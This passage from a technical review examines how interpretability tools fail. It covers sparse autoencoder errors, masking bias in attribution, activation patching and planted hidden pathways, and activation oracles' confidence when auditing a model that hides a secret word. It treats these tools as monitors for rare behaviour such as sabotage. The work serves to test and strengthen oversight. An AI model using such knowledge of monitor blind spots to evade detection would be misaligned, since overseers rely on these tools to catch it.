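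These tests all used image classifiers. A probe for harmful requests has only two classes, each covering a wide range of text, so an average code may describe its classes much less accurately than it describes a narrow class of photographs.

A vision-language model labelled each of SAID's features from the 25 training images that activated it most, then judged whether the labels of a new image's strongest features matched what the image showed. The labels matched familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, which is some reason to be more cautious about feature labels when an input is unfamiliar.

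### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

A low reconstruction error would be more reassuring if it meant that the SAE had found the features the model really uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Some features were common and others extremely rare. They measured reconstruction by

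$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\hat a\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\bar a\|^2},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them very common, and the other recovered 43%.

Feature frequency helps explain this result. The most common 9% of features accounted for roughly 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE could greatly reduce its error while ignoring the rest. But rarity isn't the whole explanation, because in a simpler test where every feature was equally common, one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance while recovering only 3 of the 3,200 features.

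An SAE could therefore have a low average error but lack features for behaviour that is rare in its training data, such as sabotage. Monitors are often meant to catch this kind of behaviour.

No one knows the true features of a real language model, so for real activations Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. One version let each feature direction rotate by up to 37° from its random start, which leaves considerable room for learning, so the result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems. Still, good scores on the usual tests don't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features.

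### Features that work on some datasets only

People often choose a feature on one dataset and then rely on it elsewhere. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable. The search used SQuAD, a set of passages and questions in which some passages don't contain the answer. The best features reached about 0.8 accuracy on SQuAD, while linear probes on the full activations reached about 0.9.

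Results on other datasets were uneven. Several of the features recognised equations that were unsolvable because a variable had no value, but they did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. At one layer, there were good features for some of the other datasets, but the search on SQuAD hadn't found them. Combining more of the SQuAD features did not improve on the best single one. The linear probes also transferred unevenly, so this isn't only a problem with SAEs.

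Reconstruction error may not reveal that an SAE feature has stopped tracking the property in its label. The decoder uses the feature's direction and strength but not the label people gave it, so the SAE can reconstruct an activation perfectly even if the label no longer fits.

An SAE's training data can also cause misleading warnings. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The specialised SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance on medical text. One specialised feature responded to infectious mononucleosis, while the general SAE's features for the same text included one for the word "often" and another for "a" and "an". A general SAE may therefore have a large error on medical text because it lacks medical features, even when the language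 model handles the text normally.

Warnings about individual features may also change when developers retrain an SAE. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, 29% of features matched when the pair was trained on text the model generated, but only 13% matched when it was trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions unlike the model's own training data. For other models, model-generated text was generally no better than ordinary web text. Suresh and colleagues found that their energy score was stable across starting values, probably because it sums contributions from all features.

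Cho and colleagues also measured how many features are what they call "fake features", which fire on more than 10% of random token sequences. An active fake feature provides very little evidence about whether the input is familiar.

### What the reconstruction error contains

The error has some structure of its own. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation, which splits the error into two parts:

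$$a - \hat a = \underbrace{Ba}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(a - \hat a - Ba)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

In the earlier example with three features, the SAE always misses the third coordinate, so the whole error, $Ba = (0,0,a_3)$, is linear. A large linear part therefore suggests that the SAE hasn't learned some directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, about half of the error was linear, although the share ranged from 15% to 72%. Larger SAEs had less linear error, but at the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active features did.

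When Engels and colleagues replaced activations with reconstructions, both parts of the reconstruction error made the model's predictions worse, each roughly in proportion to its size.

The size of the error is even easier to predict. A linear function of the activation accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared error, and large SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as small ones. A fixed threshold would therefore keep flagging familiar tokens that are always hard to reconstruct. One remedy is to flag an activation $a$ only when its squared error $E(a)$ exceeds the predicted value $c\cdot a + d$, with $c$ and $d$ fitted to trusted data. However, the predicted value could also be high for an unfamiliar activation, and this test would then miss it.

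Splitting the error can help developers decide how to handle a new source of text. The medical SAEs had smaller errors with less linear structure than the general ones, so a large linear error on medical text is a sign that retraining on such text would help. Engels and colleagues fitted $B$ to 150,000 activations, so this method is better suited to reviewing a whole source than to judging a single input.

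### Error terms in attribution graphs

Researchers also use relatives of SAEs to trace how a model arrives at an answer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic replaced parts of a language model with *transcoders*, which use sparse features to predict what a component will output. The resulting *attribution graph* shows how features influence each other and the answer. Because transcoders make mistakes, the graph also contains error nodes:

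$$m(x) = T(x) + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is the component's real output, $T(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the difference.

With the error nodes included, the replacement model behaves exactly like the original model. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the input being studied, because the errors differ from input to input. The match is guaranteed however poor the transcoders are, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is correct. A better measure is how much of the influence on the answer passes through error nodes, which people can't interpret.

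*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports two such scores. *Completeness* is the average share of the influence on each node that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the answer. The *replacement score* is the share of the input's influence on the answer that travels along paths with no error nodes. Over 100 prompts, the best design had a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617. Small gaps compound over several steps. If 90% of the influence avoids error nodes at each of five steps, only $0.9^5$, or 59%, avoids them at all five.

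A low replacement score for a prompt means that the graph leaves out much of the computation behind the model's answer. A high score is less informative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph using all of a model's own neurons has a perfect score of 1.0. Such a graph may still be no easier to understand than the model.

A graph can also have small error terms and still be wrong about what causes what. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces computations in an image generator, tests for this by removing one feature in the original model and measuring how the others change. If the changes differ from the graph's predictions, the graph is wrong about that feature's influence, regardless of the graph's replacement score.

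### Which signal to use

The choice of signal depends on what users want a warning about:

| Signal | What it warns of | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| High reconstruction error | Parts of the activation that the SAE can't express | Incorrect features or labels |
| Features unseen in trusted data | Content that the trusted data lacked | New content for which the SAE has no feature |
| Unusual pattern of features | New combinations, or a poor match with the predicted class | Changes in length, and anything the SAE can't express |
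| Much influence through error nodes | An attribution graph that leaves out part of the computation | Incorrect links between features |

None of these warnings directly shows that a probe is wrong, because the probe reads the original activation. But users can check how much of a linear probe's score the SAE accounts for:

$$w\cdot a + b = w\cdot\hat a + w\cdot(a-\hat a) + b.$$

Suppose $b = 0$ and the score is 4, with 1 coming from the reconstruction and 3 from the error. The SAE's features then account for only a quarter of the score, so they can't explain the verdict, though the verdict may still be correct. If the error contributes almost nothing to the score, the SAE captures what the probe uses, even if the total reconstruction error is large. The features can then help explain the verdict, as long as their labels are valid for that input.

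## Explanations that depend on artificial inputs or activations

A probe or an SAE leaves its validity range when someone gives it an unfamiliar input. Some other interpretability methods create unfamiliar conditions themselves, because they alter an input or an activation and observe how the output changes. The explanation then describes how the model behaves in a state that it may never reach on ordinary text.

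### Removing parts of an input

*Attribution* methods score each part of an input by its influence on the output, often by removing parts and measuring the change. LIME, for example, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on many altered copies of one input. Pixels can't be deleted from an image, so these methods usually replace them with something neutral, such as a black patch.

The replacement may itself affect the model's prediction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, the classifier labelled it healthy, although the tumour was still visible. An attribution method would treat those parts as evidence of a tumour.

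To measure this bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs ($q_k$) and on ordinary ones ($p_k$):

$$\text{bias} = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

If the model classifies half of the ordinary scans and 90% of the masked ones as healthy, the bias is 0.37. A linear correction to the model's outputs reduced the bias on several kinds of medical data. But a bias of zero means only that the predicted class frequencies match, so the model may still misclassify individual masked scans.

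The model's confidence also becomes less reliable on altered inputs. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, tested image classifiers on partly blacked-out photographs. For one classifier, recalibrating on ordinary photographs raised the worst calibration error on blacked-out ones from 0.262 to 0.306. Fitting a separate correction for each amount of blacking-out reduced it to 0.008.

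*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses the example of a model that rates the sentiment of single words to explain the underlying problem. Masking the word leaves only a placeholder token that never appeared in the training data. The model's output for that token therefore depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings, and so does any explanation that uses the output.

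Their remedy is to include masked copies of the inputs in training. This improved accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by an average of 0.7, but it requires retraining the model. A generative model could instead fill the gaps with realistic content, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that someone then has to verify that the generative model is valid too.

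### Anchors: explanations with a stated range

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced explanations that include the conditions under which they apply. An anchor is a rule such as "if the review contains both 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts that it is positive". LIME, by contrast, might give "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", and a user could wrongly expect "not" to have a positive weight in "not good" too.

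For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a rule $A$, two numbers describe the anchor:

$$\text{precision} = P_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big], \qquad \text{coverage} = P_{z \sim D}\big[A \text{ holds for } z\big].$$

Here $D$ is a distribution of altered copies of $x$, and $D(\cdot \mid A)$ contains only the copies that satisfy the rule. For text, the method creates copies by replacing words with similar words of the same part of speech. It adds conditions one at a time and tests more copies until the tests show with confidence that the precision is at least 95%. It then chooses the passing rule with the highest coverage.

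Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's answers and to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On one set of questions about a picture, students who had seen a single anchor made predictions for 32% of the questions and got 93% of those right. Students who had seen a LIME explanation made predictions for 72% and got 58% of those right, slightly worse than with no explanation. So an explanation with a clear range helped people know when to abstain.

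An anchor has a clearly stated range, but the evidence for its precision comes from the altered copies, so the 95% target applies to those and not to real inputs. On real records from three datasets, with three models each, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and fell below the target in two of the nine cases. A typical anchor covered between 1% and 29% of the records. For images, the method pastes another picture over everything outside the anchor, which Ribeiro and colleagues admit is quite unrealistic.

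### Patching and distributed alignment search

Activation patching has the same problem inside the model. Suppose a model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" and "The queen from Paris said that" with "she". A researcher patches the activation at "queen" in one layer into the king prompt, in place of the activation at "king". The usual measure of the effect is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers:

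$$\text{LD} = \ell_{\text{she}} - \ell_{\text{he}}.$$

The patch succeeds if LD changes from negative to positive.

This patch moves everything the activation contains about the queen, including information unrelated to gender. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) tries to find the part of the activation that stores a single variable:

1. The researcher chooses a variable, such as gender, and collects pairs of prompts along with the answer the model should give if only that variable changed.
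2. An invertible matrix $W$ converts each activation $h$ into new coordinates $Wh$. The researcher reserves a few of them for the variable.
3. The method copies the reserved coordinates from the source activation into the target activation and converts the result back:
$$\hat h = W^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,W h_{\text{target}} + D\,W h_{\text{source}}\big].$$
In this formula, $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the reserved coordinates and zeros elsewhere.
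4. The model continues from $\hat h$. Training adjusts $W$ to make the intended answer more likely, while the model's own weights stay fixed.
5. The researcher measures how often the intended answer appears on new pairs. This share is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

For example, suppose $W$ converts a two-dimensional activation into the sum and the difference of its coordinates, and the sum stores gender. The source $(3,1)$ has a sum of 4, and the target $(0,2)$ has a difference of $-2$. The new activation must have that sum and that difference, so it is $(1,3)$.

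The training in step 4 rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't favour activations the model would produce naturally or the mechanism the model normally uses.

Grant and colleagues found that three methods produce unnatural activations: DAS, SAE reconstructions and *mean-difference patching*, which adds the difference between the average activations of two classes. In Llama-family language models, altered activations were further from natural ones than comparable sets of natural activations were from each other, as measured by earth mover's distance (roughly the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another).

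### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues use a small network to show why such a divergence can matter. Three units read an activation with four coordinates:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4). \end{aligned}$$

The network outputs "A" if the sum of the units is positive and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. Mean-difference patching from B to A adds $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

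| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: $(1,0,1,0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: $(0,0,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: $(0,0,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after patching: $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after patching: $(0.5,0.5,1,0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the first works only through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural activation, while the second works through $u_1$, which a natural A activation also uses. The first patch's route is a *hidden pathway*, and a divergence that activates such a pathway is *pernicious* if the researcher claims to have found the network's normal mechanism. Distance from the nearest natural activation can't distinguish the two patches here, because it is 0.87 for both.

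A divergence can also be large and harmless. Adding any multiple of $(2,0,5,-3)$ to an activation leaves all three units unchanged, so the altered activation can be arbitrarily far from the natural ones without affecting the answer. In general, if $\psi$ is the rest of the network's computation and $X$ a set of activations, the harmless directions include

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}.$$

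Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. Shifting activations along a direction may leave the final answer unchanged but still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

A patch that seems harmless in one context can also cause unintended behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and an extra signal from the context. The first patched activation gives the intended answer, A, when the signal is weak. At a signal strength of 0.8 it gives C, although natural activations never give C when the signal is that weak. They call this a *dormant behavioural change*. Ruling it out would require testing every possible context.

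### Staying close to natural activations

One response is to keep altered activations near natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. At small weights, the penalty reduced divergence from natural activations without lowering accuracy. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that steering a model by moving its activations in a straight line produced predictions far from the intended ones, while moving them along the curve where natural activations lie produced much closer predictions.

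Other researchers check the size of the change after intervening. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that after interventions on Google's Gemma 3, the activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. The interventions affected the output mainly at one token position, although they changed the activations about as much at other positions. This is good evidence against general disruption of the model, but it doesn't exclude a hidden pathway that starts from that one position.

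Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell harmful from harmless divergence. Any proposed method is also hard to test, because nobody knows which interventions in an ordinary model succeed for the right reason.

### Planting hidden pathways

The benchmark in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, September 2026) gets around this by building hidden pathways into real models. It uses modified versions of GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. One task was to choose "he" or "she", as in the king example. The other was to match a verb to its subject, such as "are" after "The keys near the cabinet".

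Each planted unit reads one direction $u$ in a layer after the intervention:

$$a(x) = \max\big(0,\; u^\top \tilde{x}(x) - b\big), \qquad b = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{D}} u^\top \tilde{x}(x') + \delta.$$

Here $\tilde{x}(x)$ is the input to that layer's feed-forward part at the last token, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of benchmark prompts, and $\delta$ is a small positive margin. If the largest value on any benchmark prompt is 4.0 and the margin is 0.2, the unit stays at zero for values up to 4.2. The model therefore answers every benchmark prompt as before, but an intervention that raises the value to 5 activates the unit.

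Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time. Half of them read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, and the other half read directions in which they barely vary. There were four kinds of pathway:

| Kind | What the planted units do |
|---|---|
| Silent | Write directly to the model's output |
| Hijack | Push one existing neuron |
| Distributed | Push 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | Push 128 existing neurons but keep each within its natural range |

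With an in-range pathway, only the combination of neuron values is unnatural. For example, if two neurons naturally take the values $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, then $(1,1)$ is a new combination, even though each neuron naturally takes the value 1 at times.

To find out how an intervention succeeded, Liu and Chen ran it again with the planted pathways switched off. If it gave the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a *wrong-mechanism success*. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and several versions of DAS.

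### Why distance at the intervention fails

They first tested whether distance at the point of intervention could identify which successful interventions worked through the wrong mechanism. They used nearest-neighbour distance and *local-PCA distance*, which is the distance from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations. On the gender task, both measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and kinds of pathway. Neither exceeded 0.62 on either task.

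An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can flip the answer through a planted pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger change. Reversing the score wouldn't reliably fix this, because AUROCs on the verb task were near chance in both Pythia models (0.47 to 0.62).

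Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, ranging from 0.28 to 0.82. Grant and colleagues had proposed a more active test, which adds the unnatural part of an altered activation to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes. Its results ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

These distances do better in an easier comparison. When Liu and Chen included failed interventions and tried to detect cases where the pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the answers, nearest-neighbour distance had AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.84. A researcher who ran only this test might trust the distances, even though they fail on the successful interventions that people use as evidence.

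### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen developed an alternative that tests the computation after the intervention. *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC) starts by recording the range of each later feed-forward neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. The range runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile. The method then repeats the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, one layer after another, and measures how much of the decision disappears:

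$$\text{HPC}(\hat h) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median}_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\,|\text{LD}(x)|}.$$

Suppose an intervention gives a score difference of 3, clamping changes it to $-1$, and the typical difference on natural prompts is 4. Then HPC is $(3+1)/4 = 1$, so unnatural activity contributed as much to the intervention's score difference as the entire typical difference on natural prompts. In the small network above, natural A activations never activate $u_3$, so clamping it to zero removes the whole sum of the first patched activation and leaves the second unchanged. A harmless divergence has an HPC of zero because the later neurons don't change.

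The method needs natural prompts but no labels for which interventions are wrong. On silent, hijack and distributed pathways, its AUROC among successful interventions was between 0.82 and 1.00 for every model. These results follow partly from the test's design, because all three kinds of pathway push individual neurons outside their natural ranges and clamping returns them to those ranges. For silent pathways, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the correct label.

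In-range pathways are the harder test. Clamping individual neurons can't remove an unnatural combination of ordinary values. Liu and Chen therefore tried another version that first moves each layer's activity to the closest point on a flat surface fitted to similar natural activity. The table shows AUROCs for in-range pathways among successful interventions:

| Model | Task | Nearest-neighbour distance | HPC, clamping only | HPC, with projection |
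|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Verb | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Verb | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Verb | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verb | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helped a lot in the three larger models, but no method reliably beat chance on the gender task in Qwen. That result comes from only 6 of 24 configurations, because the others had too few wrong-mechanism successes to score. Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an open problem.

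### DAS seeks out hidden pathways

Ordinary patching may activate a hidden pathway by accident, but DAS searches for whatever produces the intended answer. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, those pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task. On the verb task, the share of such successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

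They also prevented DAS from using both the 32 directions in which natural activations varied most and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task in GPT-2, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples, and every success depended mainly on a planted pathway. So interchange intervention accuracy can be well above zero even when DAS has found nothing about the model's natural mechanism.

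In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers largely stopped unrestricted DAS from relying on planted pathways. On the gender task, the share of successes that depended mainly on these pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the pathways. Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on larger models.

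### Unmodified models

Planted pathways can test what a detector is able to find, but not how often hidden pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen ran HPC with clamping on the same four models without planted pathways. For ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task had an HPC above 1. When restricted DAS had to avoid only the direction of greatest variation and the original DAS direction, none of its 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B had an HPC above 1.

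In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes of restricted DAS on the verb task exceeded 1, as did 10 of 71 on the gender task. All of these came from interventions at the last token, which pushed normally active neurons outside their usual ranges, much as the hijack and distributed pathways do. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm that the model never uses the same mechanism on natural inputs. Later layers may also compensate when the method clamps a neuron, which makes HPC a less accurate measure of what the decision relied on.

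The low rates elsewhere are good evidence that ordinary interventions on these tasks rarely depend on neurons outside their natural ranges, but they provide almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of in-range values. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes from the three kinds of pathway that push neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways.

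### Where a validity check has to look

Measuring divergence at the point of intervention isn't enough to determine whether an explanation is valid, because the same divergence can be harmless or pernicious depending on what later layers do with it. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the pernicious cases. At those thresholds, the distance measures also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless cases, while HPC flagged none.

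Looking at later layers isn't enough on its own either. Liu and Chen tested a score that measures how unusual later activity is without changing it. On the three easier kinds of pathway, its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.99 across all interventions but only 0.57 to 0.94 among successful ones. Later activity can be unusual without affecting the answer. Clamping that activity shows whether the decision depends on it, but requires at least one more run of the model for each intervention.

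The check also has to match the claim. If a developer claims only that an intervention can control a model's behaviour, a hidden pathway may be acceptable. If the developer claims that the model normally uses a particular mechanism, the check has to cover every place where another mechanism could operate. HPC examines only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention or an earlier token.

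## Whether activation oracles know when they are wrong

An activation oracle also relies on an intervention, because its user inserts activations from the model under study (the *target*) into the oracle. Its right and wrong answers read much the same. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they acknowledge that the oracles often answer even when confidence is low.

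### How an activation enters the oracle

For open models, the oracle is a copy of the original chat model with a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Training adjusts only the adapter, using activations paired with questions and correct answers. In about 600,000 of the million training examples, the correct answer is the text just before or after the point the activations came from.

The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the target's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder:

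$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

If $h = (0,10)$ and $v = (3,4)$, the method rescales $v$ to length 10, giving $(6,8)$, and adds it to $h$ to get $(6,18)$. The rescaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers and sources without separate tuning. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation instead of replacing $h$ because replacement at this layer made the activations at the placeholders grow 100,000-fold during training.

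The formula implies that the length of $v$ never reaches the oracle. An activation of $(30,40)$ also gives $(6,18)$, even if nothing in the training data was nearly that long. The formula likewise removes any warning that an input is unusually short. Karvonen and colleagues sometimes give the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changed almost nothing, that difference may be mostly noise, but the formula adds it at the same strength as any other input.

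This is an inference from the formula, and it doesn't show how often unusual lengths accompany wrong answers. The direction of $v$ reaches the oracle, so an unusual direction could still affect the answer. A user could measure the length, or a Mahalanobis distance, before inserting the activation.

### Vague and invented answers

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried published oracles on Qwen3 models, mostly while a 32-billion-parameter model reasoned through problems. A language model judge classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. For example, "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any mathematics problem. More specific answers were sometimes made up. When the target model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering the number of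 eggs laid by two hens.

Another test used two versions of each puzzle, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. The oracle reported missing information in 78% of cases with incomplete puzzles, but also in 59% of cases with complete ones. Jakkli and colleagues then gave the target the incomplete puzzle and inserted the exact words the target had written for the complete one. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict as for the complete puzzle, even though a necessary fact was now missing.

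They suspect that the oracle often answers by recovering the nearby text from the activations, which they call *text inversion*. Most of the training examples reward this skill. Such an answer may be correct, but a user could have got it by reading the text.

The oracle can also answer from information in its own weights. On questions about politically censored topics, it revealed censored facts at least as readily without inserted activations as with them. Running the oracle without activations is therefore a useful control, because an answer that stays the same isn't evidence about the target's internal state.

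Some failures are less serious than they look because only the oracle's threshold for answering "Yes" is wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. But the gap between its "Yes" and "No" scores had an AUROC of 0.83, so the activations did affect the answer. Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on a similar task, from 20 prompts, so a bad threshold may not explain every poor result.

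### Five measures of confidence

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests whether any measure of confidence can separate an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. It uses a game in which the target model has learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it, and the oracle has to name the word from the target's activations. Because the word doesn't appear in the text, the oracle can't find it through text inversion, which only reconstructs the text from the activations.

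The study covered four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Gemma families. Combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 samples per method and oracle. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%, depending on the oracle and the method. The five methods were:

- **Answer probability:** multiply the probabilities that the oracle gives to the tokens of its answer word.
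- **Agreement:** ask the same question twenty times with random sampling, and take the share of samples that give the most common answer.
- **Stated number:** ask the oracle how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.
- **Scored labels:** ask the same thing, but compute the oracle's probability for each of five labels from "very low" to "very high". The version in the table below uses the probability of "very high".
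- **Forced choice:** compute the probability of each of the 20 possible secret words, rescale these to add up to 1, and choose the highest.

To measure calibration, Torrielli and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

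where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers are in bin $b$. They also report how well each measure ranks correct answers above wrong ones, as an AUROC. The table gives the range over the four oracles, with agreement at the standard sampling temperature of 1.0:

| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Agreement | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Stated number | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |
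| Scored labels | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| Forced choice | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |

An activation oracle's stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In one example, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters was hiding the word "blue", and the oracle stated 100% confidence both when it named the word and when it gave a wrong answer. Agreement across 20 samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B stated its confidence as "100" almost every time but was right 21.7% of the time, which accounts for its calibration error of 0.783.

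Scoring each confidence label by the probability the oracle gives it recovers some of the information missing from the number the oracle writes. "Very high" is the most probable label for nearly every answer, but its probability tends to be higher when the answer is right. So the oracle does compute something related to its own reliability.

A measure can have a low calibration error and still be poor at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Answer probability had its lowest calibration error, 0.037, on Gemma 2 9B, but its AUROC there was only 0.666.

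Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the samples vary. On Gemma 2 9B, the calibration error of agreement was 0.613 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.040 at 1.75. The best temperature differs between oracles, but five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature. Ten samples gave most of the benefit of twenty.

Torrielli and colleagues also tested whether the oracle's answer stayed the same when they multiplied the added term in the insertion formula by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. This measure had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.76 on three oracles but 0.495 on Gemma 2 9B, so it was less reliable than agreement.

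### Why forced choice does so well

As well as improving the confidence, forced choice raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. When the oracle wrote freely, almost all its wrong answers were either empty or words outside the list, such as "secret" or "password". On those samples, forced choice found the right word 32–48% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The activations had influenced the oracle's probabilities, but generic words were more probable than the right answer.

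An auditor has to know the possible answers in advance, though. Forced choice can never answer "none of these", because its confidence in word $j$ is

$$c_j = \frac{P(w_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{20} P(w_i)}.$$

Suppose the real secret isn't on the list of 20 words, and the oracle gives "ship" a probability of 0.0002 and each of the other 19 words 0.00001. Forced choice rescales these probabilities to sum to 1, so the oracle's answer becomes "ship" with 51% confidence. The calibration results don't cover this case, since the right word was always on the list.

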